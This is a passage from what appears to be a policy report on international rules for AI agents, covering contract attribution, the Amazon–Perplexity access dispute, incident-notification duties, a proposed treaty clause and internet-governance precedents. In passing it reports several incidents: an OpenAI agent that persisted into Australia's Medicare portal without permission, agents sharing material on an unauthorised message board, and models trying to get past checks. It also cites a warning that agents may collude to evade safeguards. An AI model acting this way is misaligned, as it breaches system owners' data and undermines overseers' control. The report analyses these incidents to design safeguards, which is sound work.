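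Article 7 covers attribution, which here means linking an action to a person or company instead of to the machine. The term has a different meaning in the law of state responsibility. The parties can agree on a procedure for attribution. If they have not, the action is attributed to whoever used the system for that purpose, and a court may consider who deployed it, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A company cannot disown its agent's action only because the result was unexpected. Under Article 10, using an automated system does not excuse a company from obeying the law.

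Article 8 makes an exception to this for actions by an agent that its user could not reasonably have expected. The other party cannot rely on such an action if it knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The article is optional. Some drafters thought a special rule for machines was unnecessary and might disturb national contract law, while others thought some countries would find it useful.

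### What a model law can do

A model law is a text that a parliament can copy into its own statutes. It needs no signature or ratification and creates no duty towards other states, so a parliament can leave out Article 8, reword Article 7 or repeal the whole law later. If many countries copy the text closely, a trader faces much the same rules in all of them. But unlike a treaty, a model law cannot oblige one government to preserve an agent's logs for another or to enforce a foreign judgment.

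Model laws spread more easily than treaties. The convention had 21 parties by mid-2026, according to UNCITRAL's status list. UNCITRAL also lists 88 states with legislation based on or influenced by the 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce. The convention's parties include Singapore, Thailand and Russia, though Russia applies it only when the contracting businesses have agreed to use it. China has signed but not ratified it, and neither the United States nor any EU member appears on the status list. The US absence makes little difference to the basic validity of contracts, because nearly every US state has adopted a 1999 uniform statute that recognises contracts between the parties' "electronic agents".

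The 2024 model law on automated contracting has yet to spread in this way. It was not among the six enactments of UNCITRAL model laws recorded during 2025 (UNCITRAL, 2026). A newer Commonwealth text is meant to help member countries adopt UNCITRAL's recent model laws (Slaw, *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*). In July 2026, UNCITRAL told its secretariat to help the European Law Institute and other expert bodies develop model contract terms for automated contracting, according to an observer's account in ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026). These terms may matter sooner than legislation because companies can adopt them without waiting for a parliament, and what the parties have agreed takes precedence over both Article 7 and Article 8 of the 2024 model law.

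### A desk at a tenth of its price

Suppose a furniture maker in Singapore lets an AI agent quote prices to trade customers. The agent misreads a discount sheet and offers desks at S$42 each instead of S$420. A hotel group in Manila has its own AI agent comparing suppliers, and it accepts the offer for 300 desks within a minute. Nobody at either company sees the exchange until the next morning, when the maker refuses to supply S$126,000 worth of desks for S$12,600. Singapore and the Philippines are both parties to the convention, and the contract specifies Singapore law. Assume that Singapore has enacted the whole model law, including Article 8.

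The maker's first two arguments fail easily under both instruments. It cannot deny that there is a contract just because no human agreed to the price, since the convention and the model law both reject that as a sufficient reason. It also cannot say that the offer came from the software or its developer, because the maker was using the agent to sell desks. It may have a claim against the developer for supplying a faulty product, but neither text covers that. Article 14 of the convention doesn't help the maker either, because no person typed anything.

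The maker's best argument is Article 8. The maker probably meets the first condition, unless it had seen the agent misread discount sheets before. The second condition concerns what the hotel group knew or should have known, and the law on this is uncertain. Under UNCITRAL's guide, the test is what a reasonable person in the same situation would have known. A purchasing manager who read the offer would suspect an error at S$42. But no manager read it, and a reasonable company may leave orders of this size to software. The guide does not say whether the court should apply the test to a manager who reads the offer or to a company that leaves the order to software.

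If Singapore had not enacted Article 8, its law of mistake would decide the case. Singapore's courts have ruled on both simpler versions of the problem. In January 2003 a Singapore retailer's website offered laser printers at S$66 instead of S$3,854. Six friends ordered 1,606 of them, and the site confirmed the orders automatically. The Court of Appeal held in 2005 that there was no contract, because the buyers knew the price was a mistake.

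The second case had software on both sides. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, led to trades at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2, the trading firm that had profited, sued. In 2020 most of the judges ruled that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. Because B2C2's program could only follow its instructions, the judges considered what its programmer had known, and found that he had not set out to exploit anyone's mistake. One judge dissented, arguing that the court should ask what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

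The majority's test does not fit this sale well, because the hotel group's agent was not following fixed instructions about prices and the people who built it knew nothing about the sale. The agent's log might contain a note that the price was probably an error. Article 7 makes the agent's acceptance the hotel group's own, but it does not cover whether the group also "knows" what is in the log. The drafters considered a rule on a party's state of mind and decided to leave the question to judges.

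Model contract terms could fill this gap by treating a company as knowing whatever its agent recorded. On its own, that rule would reward companies for keeping no records, so the terms would also have to require logs.

Small changes to the facts can make the case much easier:

| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The maker's agent offers S$378 because it misjudged demand | The maker is bound, since a 10 per cent discount would not make a buyer suspicious |
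| A hotel clerk orders on the maker's website and types 3,000 instead of 300 | The convention lets the clerk withdraw the error if the site offered no chance to correct it |
| The sale takes place on a marketplace whose rules cancel sales at obviously wrong prices | The marketplace's rules decide, because Article 8 gives way to them |

The convention and the model law cover only contracts. Neither would help the landowner whose entry an agent changed, because the landowner had no contract with anyone involved.

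### Amazon's attempt to keep out an outside agent

An AI agent can buy from a platform only if the platform gives it access. In November 2025 Amazon, which runs the largest online marketplace in the United States, sued the American AI company Perplexity in a federal court in California to keep out the assistant in its Comet web browser, which can shop for users. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes Amazon's complaint that the assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts at their request, did not identify itself as an AI agent, and broke Amazon's terms of service. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian statute.

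On 9 March 2026 the trial judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending the full case. In her view, Perplexity needed Amazon's permission, and Amazon's customers could not give it on the company's behalf. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's site and told it to destroy data it had obtained there (eWeek, *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*). Perplexity appealed, arguing that Amazon wanted to stifle competition with its own AI tools and to "bombard" shoppers with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

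The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the injunction on 4 August. It was the first federal appeals court to rule on how the access law applies to AI agents. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works. According to the judges, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, and gets back instructions on how to navigate the site. They concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the assistant as a tool. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the court decided this on the facts presented. The ruling decided only the injunction, not the lawsuit itself.

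The decision gives agents less freedom than the headlines suggested. The court did not order Amazon to admit Comet, so Amazon can still try to block it by technical means. Whether someone broke the site's terms is a separate contract question. The reasoning also fits an agent that works through a customer's own browser and account much better than one that runs on its operator's servers. It would do little to help OpenAI in the Medicare case, where the company was itself the user and had no account holder's permission to rely on.

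Courts elsewhere are free to disagree. A shopper in Lisbon may use the same assistant on a Spanish shop's website, and a Spanish judge could decide that the AI company, not the shopper, is accessing the site. The Budapest Convention requires its members to criminalise access "without right", but it does not specify who is accessing a system when a person sends an agent. A treaty on agents would have to specify this. The Ninth Circuit's answer is reasonable for an agent that stays within its user's account. Once the agent does more than the user could lawfully do there, its operator should no longer be able to treat it as the user's tool.

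### What platforms may demand, and from whom they take orders

Amazon also objected that the assistant had not identified itself. No general international rule requires an agent to do so. Article 9 of the 2024 model law leaves disclosure duties to other legislation. The EU's AI Act requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but this does not cover an agent that deals only with a website's server. A platform can require disclosure in its terms, and the identifiers discussed in the previous section would make that requirement easy to meet.

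A platform with its own shopping agent could use information about outside agents to turn rivals away. A treaty could let platforms exclude outside agents for security, fraud or excessive traffic, but require them to apply the same rules to their own agents and to foreign ones.

UNCITRAL is examining platforms' power over the businesses that use them. Its *Exploratory work on digital platforms and private law* (2026) lists machines among the possible types of user. It describes contracts that platforms write alone and can change at will, and that send disputes to costly arbitration in distant places. China's e-commerce law already requires platforms to consult on changes to their rules. Experts at an April meeting broadly supported a few duties as a starting point, such as telling users when they have broken the rules and taking reasonable care that the platform works. UNCITRAL's project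 deliberately avoids consumer protection and competition law, so it may do little about a platform that favours its own AI agent.

A notice from a foreign authority is usually only a request. In the land register case, country E might ask the marketplace in country D to withdraw the connector that let the agent write to the register. Unless the marketplace has a business or assets in E, it can wait for an order from D's own authorities. American platforms have even less reason to act quickly, because US law shields them from most liability for what others post.

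The EU's Digital Services Act goes further for platforms that serve people in the Union, wherever the company is based. If anyone sends a hosting service a sufficiently precise notice of illegal content and the service does nothing, it may lose its protection from liability. It must also report back on orders from member states' authorities. But a connector that can write to registers may be a lawful tool, so E might struggle to show that the listing itself is illegal.

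A treaty could require platforms to suspend a tool or account for, say, 48 hours when another member state's designated authority reports that an agent is altering or deleting data. The platform's home state would then decide whether to extend the suspension. The grounds would have to stay this narrow, because otherwise governments could use the procedure against agents that gather news.

### Trade agreements and source code

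Trade agreements have begun to mention AI, usually in cautious language. A China–Mauritius agreement signed in 2019 mentions it in passing. The first agreement with a separate article on AI was the Australia–Singapore Digital Economy Agreement of 2020, according to a UN database cited in *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet* (Kushe and Mugdha, 2025). Such articles typically commit governments to try to cooperate, exchange information or promote responsible use, which is very hard to enforce. Kushe and Mugdha count only 18 agreements since 2020 that provide for AI at all, and cite a World Trade Organization finding that 2 per cent of regional trade and digital economy agreements had an explicit AI provision in October 2025. They think trade agreements cannot replace multilateral rules but are the only workable way to harmonise AI regulation for now.

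In July 2024 about 80 WTO members published an agreed text on electronic commerce, including electronic contracts, electronic signatures and customs duties on digital transmissions. Its adoption had stalled by late 2025 because any single WTO member can block a smaller group's agreement from being added to WTO rules. The text has no rule on source code, the human-readable instructions of a program. The United States had withdrawn its support for such a rule in October 2023, saying it wanted room to regulate large technology companies.

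Many bilateral and regional trade agreements forbid governments to demand a foreign company's source code as a condition of selling in their markets. This protects the company against officials who might pass its code to a local competitor. But a regulator investigating an AI agent may have a legitimate reason to examine its code. The agreement that the United States, Mexico and Canada signed in 2018 is meant to allow for this. It protects source code and the algorithms expressed in it, but lets a regulator or court demand them for a specific investigation, inspection or proceeding, with safeguards against leaks.

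That exception would probably cover an inquiry after an agent had damaged a register. It is less clear that a government could inspect every agent before letting it write to a register, because a routine check is hard to call "specific".

Source code may be the wrong focus for this dispute, because a modern agent's behaviour comes largely from its model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and from the instructions it receives. An inspector who read the program connecting the model to its tools would learn fairly little about why the agent changed an owner's name. Kushe and Mugdha note that current digital trade chapters do not cover weights, safety documents or auditability. They want future agreements to give regulators cross-border access to audit logs for high-risk systems. A treaty on agents could therefore leave the source-code bans in place and state that they do not prevent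 a regulator from demanding logs, instructions and a working copy to test. Developers would find that easier to accept than handing over weights, which a thief could use to run the model.

### Harm from agents that meet

Inspecting one agent at a time can still miss what happens when several companies' agents interact. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, argued this in a 2025 essay, using the example of the American stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010. Trading programs reacted to one another's sales, and each could have been working as its owner intended. SIPRI put the cost of the 15-minute fall at about $1 trillion, although prices recovered most of that loss the same afternoon.

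The SIPRI essay also warns that agents might collude, or learn from one another how to get around their safeguards. Its evidence came mainly from laboratory tests. The incidents of July 2026 made the worry about learning more concrete, since agents in the British test used notes left by earlier agents, and OpenAI's agents shared material on an unauthorised message board. But in each case the agents worked on the same or similar tasks for one operator, so we can infer little from these cases about how a hotel group's agent would behave with a stranger's agent.

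Finding out would require tests that combine different developers' agents, and SIPRI found no framework that required or even enabled laboratories to run them. It proposes shared norms of behaviour for agents, as well as neutral test environments that bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union could help coordinate. The tests seem more urgent, because it is hard to write norms for behaviour that nobody has yet studied.

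The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, studied who could control interactions between AI agents. The Australian government commissioned the study and released it in August 2026 as the first publication of its AI Safety Institute. According to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026), the study describes three tiers based on how much governance the agents share: singular governance, federated governance and open environments. For each tier, it identifies who may be able to apply particular controls and where nobody currently can.

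The desk sale shows why the tier matters. If both companies trade on one marketplace, its operator can pause the agents and cancel the order under rules that both accepted. Stock exchanges used such rules after the flash crash to cancel thousands of trades at prices more than 60 per cent away from those before the fall. If the two agents find each other on the open web, no operator has that power. The companies have to negotiate or go to court, and by the time they do, the hotel group's agent may have resold the desks to a buyer in a third country.

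## Warning other states about an incident

A government must know about an incident before it can trace the operator, demand logs or ask a platform to suspend a tool. Australia found out about the Medicare intrusion because OpenAI chose to send an email. A duty to notify would require the state with authority over the operator to warn other states that may be affected by certain kinds of incident.

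Drafters would have to decide what triggers the duty to warn, who must report to whom, how quickly, what the report must contain, and what the receiving state may do with the information. Governments have already settled all of this for nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks.

### Two duties already in force

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told no other country. On the morning of 28 April, detectors at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear power station more than 1,000 kilometres away, picked up radioactive contamination on a worker's shoes. Swedish officials questioned Moscow, and the Soviet news agency issued a statement of a few sentences that evening. On 26 September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It entered into force a month later.

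The World Health Organization (WHO) rewrote the International Health Regulations in 2005, after China had concealed the early months of the SARS epidemic. The previous version covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The new one took effect in 2007, binds nearly every country and covers any event that might become an international health emergency.

| Part of the duty | Early Notification Convention | International Health Regulations |
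|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release of radioactive material, actual or likely, that may cross a border and affect another state's radiological safety | An event that may be an international health emergency, judged by four questions |
| Who reports | The state with jurisdiction over the facility or activity | The state where the event occurs, through one designated office |
| To whom | The states that may be physically affected, and the IAEA | The WHO |
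| How fast | "Forthwith", with no number of hours | Within 24 hours of assessing the event, which should itself take no more than 48 hours |
| Content | Time, place and nature at once; then the cause, the release, the weather and protective measures | Laboratory results, source of the risk, cases, deaths and measures taken |
| Permitted use | Unrestricted, unless the sender gave the information in confidence | The WHO tells other states in confidence what they need to respond, and publishes only under listed conditions |

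The four questions in the health regulations are the part most worth copying. Officials ask whether the event's impact is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread across borders, and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade because of it. If the answer to any two is yes, they must notify. A few diseases, such as smallpox, must always be reported. Officials can answer the questions before a laboratory has identified the cause, and not recognising an event is a reason to report it. Officials in Canberra were unsure for some time whether the Medicare intrusion was anything new.

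The WHO may also act on reports from journalists, doctors or other governments. It then asks the country concerned to confirm them, and the country must give at least a first reply within 24 hours. Neither treaty provides a penalty for countries that stay silent.

### How well states have complied

The nuclear convention has had few serious tests. When the Fukushima accident began in March 2011, Japan's regulator contacted the IAEA on the day of the earthquake. A few weeks later the plant's owner released thousands of tonnes of mildly radioactive water into the sea, and South Korea complained that nobody had warned it.

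A worse failure came in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fuel. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals and suspected the Mayak reprocessing plant. Russia denied that there had been an accident, and no state has reported one. The concentrations over Europe were too low to endanger anyone, so even a state that knew it was the source could have argued that the convention did not require it to report the release.

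Compliance with the health regulations has varied more. On 31 December 2019 the WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice the city had published and from a disease-reporting website. It asked China for information on 1 January and received an answer on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline. Chinese laboratories had also sequenced the new coronavirus days before one team published the genome on 11 January.

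South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, as the regulations ask. Within two days, Britain, the United States and the European Union had announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa. The regulations allow such measures only with a scientific justification, but governments often ignore this requirement. These restrictions give health ministries a reason to wait a little longer before reporting next time. An AI treaty would create the same incentive to delay if governments responded to each notice by banning the developer's products.

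In both fields, outsiders often found the evidence first. Swedish engineers did so in 1986, and Transluce's researchers did much the same in 2026 using public scan records.

### Crisis hotlines

A hotline lets governments talk to each other but does not oblige them to. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a teleprinter hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, during which some messages had taken half a day to arrive and be decoded. They had no duty to use it until 1971, when they agreed to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war.

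The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. When American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that the US and China had held no official dialogue on AI since May 2024. In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start one. On 20 September, at talks in Manhattan, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a communication channel and nothing like a treaty.

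Both governments announced the result after Xi's state visit that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House had said that both leaders agreed to call the technology super intelligence, but the Chinese text still called it AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, and that China's one-page statement gave few details.

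*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House fact sheet did not define an incident. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also confirmed that they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what would qualify as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert.

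Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* suggests that a lack of bureaucratic capacity may limit the dialogue sooner than mistrust does, because many agencies with overlapping mandates would take part.

Suppose an American company's agent enters a Chinese province's health statistics site, much as OpenAI's agent entered Australia's, and copies program files. Under Bessent's original threshold, Washington would probably have nothing to report, since this is hardly a national security event. Under the November wording, whether Washington would have to report it depends on what "serious" means.

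According to EconoTimes, Bessent later said that each government would report incidents involving "its" models, but "its" is also ambiguous. For example, nobody has established who was running the Chinese models that tried to get past checks at the US Environmental Protection Agency. If the operator was a student in Texas who had downloaded a model, Beijing would not have known about the incident and could not have warned anyone.

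It is unclear whether the November talks took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that the governments had announced no separate date for them. Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen two days later, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump told NBC they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". The main AI result Bessent reported from the trip was an agreement that no major military operation should start without human involvement. His remarks in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) don't mention the incident channel or a separate round of talks.

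As of early December, neither government appears to have announced such a round. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so both governments may be counting the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing body that draws on the two countries' 1998 agreement on military encounters at sea. They argue that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. The maritime talks are only a partly encouraging precedent, because China cancelled them in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and did not resume them until 2024.

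### Secrets, companies and false alarms

Governments will object to sending a notice because it might reveal what an unreleased model can do or which security flaw it used. The victim needs to know about the flaw, which is in its own system, but telling third countries before anyone has fixed it is dangerous. The first notice should therefore go only to the affected state. It will reveal some information about the model, but it can describe what the agent did without explaining how the developer built it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, thinks the United States and China could start with limited technical exchanges of this kind.

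AI agents used by militaries and intelligence services are harder to cover. The nuclear convention lets states choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, although all five recognised nuclear powers have said that they would. An AI treaty would probably need a similar exception to attract the same countries, but then a government whose intelligence service lost control of an agent would not have to report it.

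The objection that companies learn of incidents before governments do is the most serious of the three, because this is what happened in 2026. The 24-hour limit in the health regulations starts only when the state has assessed an event, so a government that is never told of an incident can't miss the deadline. Most AI developers don't have the licences and resident inspectors that nuclear plants have, and a duty that applied only to states would have done almost nothing for Australia.

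The treaty would therefore have to oblige each state to make its own companies report incidents. California has required this of large AI developers since January 2026. As enacted, its law gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the law defines these incidents mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so it probably does not cover the Medicare intrusion.

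A reporting duty can also discourage a company from investigating. If the time limit for reporting starts only when the company is certain an incident occurred, its lawyers may prefer not to find out. The time limit should start when the company has reason to suspect an incident, and the treaty should state that a notice is not an admission of fault.

The remaining objection is that a warning, or the event behind it, could start a crisis. A text from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that states could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for deliberate escalation. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when to give notice and no common understanding of how to respond.

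States usually have good reason to notify each other about an incident, since an unexplained intrusion looks more like an attack than an explained one. But the explanation has to reach the right people. In January 1995, Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear command case was activated. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message never reached the crews.

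A government could also falsely report an "accident" to cover up an attack it had ordered. A notice should therefore give the sender no legal protection, and the receiving state should be free to demand the sender's logs and check the account against its own logs.

### The Medicare intrusion under a model clause

A clause that borrows from both treaties might read:

1. If an agent run by an operator in one party's territory acts on a computer system in another party's territory, the first party shall notify the second when the answer to at least two of these questions is yes. Does the system belong to a government or an essential service? Did the agent keep trying after the system refused it? Did the agent read non-public data, or create, change or delete any data without permission? Could it, or agents like it, still be doing so?
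2. Each party shall require operators to report such an event to it within 24 hours of having reason to suspect it. The party shall inform the other party's contact point, which shall be available at all hours, within a further 24 hours.
3. The first notice shall give the time, the system, the agent's known actions, whether the agent has stopped, and a person to call. A fuller report shall follow within 14 days.
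4. The receiving party may use the notice to protect systems, warn their owners and investigate. It shall not publish an unrepaired flaw, or restrict the operator's other services because of the notice alone.
5. A party with evidence from any other source may ask about an event and shall receive a first answer within 24 hours.

The duty falls on the operator's state because a developer may not know who has downloaded its model. The Medicare case easily meets the test, with a yes to each of the first three questions. Nobody would have to decide whether it was a "hack", because the answers would be the same if the files had needed no password.

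| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the clause would have required |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal | Nothing yet, because nobody had noticed |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by this date | OpenAI's 24 hours start, at the latest |
| 13 August | No notice | OpenAI reports to the American government |
| 14 August | No notice | The American government tells Australia's contact point |
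| 28 August | No notice | Australia receives the fuller report |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia | Nothing new |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office heard | Nothing new |

The first notice could have been very short, giving the time, the portal's name, the few actions that OpenAI later described to Services Australia, and whether the run had ended. Australia would have known about the incident 27 days before the email arrived, and the notice would have gone to an office that was expecting such notices.

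The agent's failed attempt on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare would probably count too, because that agency is also public and the agent seems to have persisted. Governments worried about too many notices could require three yes answers instead of two. That would exclude most failed attempts but still cover the Medicare intrusion.

The US–China channel could not have carried this warning because it connects only two governments. A treaty with 50 members would need either 50 contact points that can reach each other directly or a central office like the IAEA's.

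The clause would not have shortened the eight weeks between the intrusion and OpenAI's discovery of it. To discover intrusions sooner, operators would have to check what their agents do on other people's systems. They could, for instance, search the logs every week for foreign government sites that had refused a request. If OpenAI had found the intrusion this way by 26 June, Australia would have heard by 28 June.

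## What internet governance shows about shared rules

The internet is the nearest precedent for shared rules on AI agents, because it also crosses borders and private companies run most of it. Technical standards written by engineers govern how it works almost everywhere, although no treaty requires anyone to follow them. In 2012, governments split into two groups over a telecommunications treaty that touched on the internet. Rules on computer crime and on states' own conduct online have done better than that treaty but worse than the standards.

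Throughout this history, governments have disagreed about who should make the rules. In the multilateral model, states negotiate with each other, often at the United Nations, while in the multi-stakeholder model, companies, engineers and civil society groups also take part. Watney dates the open disagreement to a UN summit held in two stages in 2003 and 2005, where China and Russia wanted more control for governments and Western states defended the multi-stakeholder model. The summit led to the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly meeting where participants discuss policy but make no binding decisions.

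### Standards that spread without a treaty

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's basic standards, such as the rules for splitting data into packets and reassembling them at the other end. It has no formal membership, and anyone can join its mailing lists. Its working groups decide by "rough consensus" rather than by vote. The chair judges whether the group has dealt with the objections, even if some people still disagree. The IETF then publishes the text for anyone to use free of charge.

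Networks follow these standards because a network that departs from them cuts itself off. If a telephone company in Nairobi switched to its own packet format, its customers could not load a page from anywhere else until the company switched back. The company would face the consequences within minutes, even if no regulator noticed.

Internet names also need somebody to keep a list. When a person types a web address, their computer looks it up through a chain of servers that starts from one master list, the root zone, which records who runs .com, .ke and every other ending. With two rival lists, the same address could lead to a bank's website in one country and a thief's copy of it in another. Almost everyone therefore uses the same list. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit founded in 1998, coordinates it.

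ICANN worked under a contract with the US Commerce Department, which had to approve each change to the list. Other governments resented this. In March 2014 the department offered to give up the role, provided that no government or group of governments took its place. The contract lapsed on 1 October 2016, a day after a federal judge in Texas refused to let four US states block the change. ICANN's community of companies, engineers, user groups and governments can now remove its board. Ordinary users noticed no difference, which suggests that the system had not depended on American oversight.

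ICANN has also avoided using its position to punish anyone. In 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's government asked it to remove .ru from the list. ICANN refused, saying it had to stay neutral and that taking sides would damage trust in the system.

Voluntary adoption works much less well when ignoring a standard mainly harms other people. In 2000 the IETF recommended that networks block outgoing packets with forged sender addresses, which attackers use to flood a victim's servers while hiding where the traffic comes from. Most of the benefit goes to people outside the network that installs the filter. More than 25 years later, many networks still let forged packets out.

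Daugirdas argues in *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance* that private rule-making also lasts only while states tolerate it. For example, accountants' associations founded the International Accounting Standards Board, but as more countries relied on its standards, it had to accept a monitoring board under state control. Daugirdas finds that developing countries often fear companies will gain influence at their expense, while authoritarian governments fear that domestic critics will find allies abroad. The argument is somewhat weaker for the root zone, because a government can block names at home but can't easily make the rest of the world use a different list.

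### The Dubai conference of 2012

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency for telecommunications. In 1988 its members agreed on regulations for how telephone companies connect international calls and pay each other for them. Delegates met in Dubai in December 2012 to update the regulations, and argued mainly about whether they should cover the internet.

Russia, China, Saudi Arabia and several other states proposed that governments should have equal rights to manage the internet, including the names and addresses that ICANN coordinates. They withdrew the proposal, but the conference kept a non-binding resolution that gave the ITU a part in the internet's development. Late at night, the chair had asked delegations to raise their nameplates if they supported the resolution, and then said this had not been a vote.

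The delegates also fought over a new article under which states would "endeavour" to prevent unsolicited bulk messages, or spam. The United States and its allies objected that network operators often cannot identify spam without inspecting what people write, and that censors could use the article as a pretext. A proposal from European telephone companies to charge content providers for delivering their traffic failed. Near the end, delegates voted 77 to 33 to recognise that states have a right of access to international telecommunication services. Supporters wanted protection against being cut off by sanctions.

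Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 did, including Russia, China, Brazil and much of Africa and the Arab world. The United States, most of Europe, Canada, Australia, Japan and India did not. The revised regulations took effect in 2015 among the states that had accepted them, while the others stayed under the 1988 text. Traffic between the two groups continued as before, because it depended on the engineers' standards and on contracts between networks.

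The disputed text required little of anyone. The states that refused it mainly worried that governments might later use it to claim authority over the internet.

### Two cybercrime conventions

The Council of Europe, a 46-state organisation separate from the EU, opened the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime for signature in 2001. Other countries can join by invitation, after a review of their criminal law and safeguards and with the consent of every party (Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, *From Budapest to Hanoi*, 2025). On 2 June 2026, the convention had 82 parties, and 13 more states had invitations to join (Council of Europe, *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime*, 2026).

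China, India and Russia stayed outside. Russia circulated a draft UN treaty in 2017, and two years later the General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to start negotiations, with the United States and Europe opposed. The Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime by consensus on 24 December 2024. It is not yet in force. As of 4 December 2026, 96 countries had signed it, not including the United States, and only three had ratified it, of the 40 needed, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026). The three are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*. Russia's government plans to submit the treaty to parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* (2026).

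| | Budapest Convention | UN Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 2004, with 82 parties in June 2026 | Not in force, with 3 ratifications of the 40 it needs |
| Offences in both | Illegal access, interception, interference with data or systems, misuse of hacking tools, forgery, fraud, child sexual abuse material | The same |
| Offences in only one | Copyright infringement | Grooming of children, sharing intimate images without consent, money laundering |
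| Crimes for which police can seek evidence abroad | Any crime with electronic evidence | The convention's own offences, and any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
| Safeguards | National law must protect rights adequately; names specific human rights treaties | National law must protect rights in line with the state's own international obligations |

Police who need data from another country normally ask its authorities to obtain it, a process called mutual legal assistance. This can take months, and the data may disappear before then, so both conventions add faster steps. In the land register case, suppose country E's police suspect that somebody hacked the register. They call country A's contact point, which must be available day and night. A's authorities order the company to preserve the agent's logs, for up to 90 days at a time under the UN text. They can also quickly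 disclose enough traffic data to show which other service providers were involved, which may lead E to the server in country C. E then makes a formal request for the logs, and A's authorities obtain them from the company and send them to E.

The Budapest Convention also lets police access data stored in another member state if a person with lawful authority over the data agrees. Russia regarded this as a breach of sovereignty, and the UN text has no such rule. A newer protocol to the Budapest Convention would let investigators ask a foreign provider directly for a subscriber's name, which would help trace an agent's operator. In June 2026, the protocol had four of the five ratifications it needs to take effect.

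### Objections on human rights grounds

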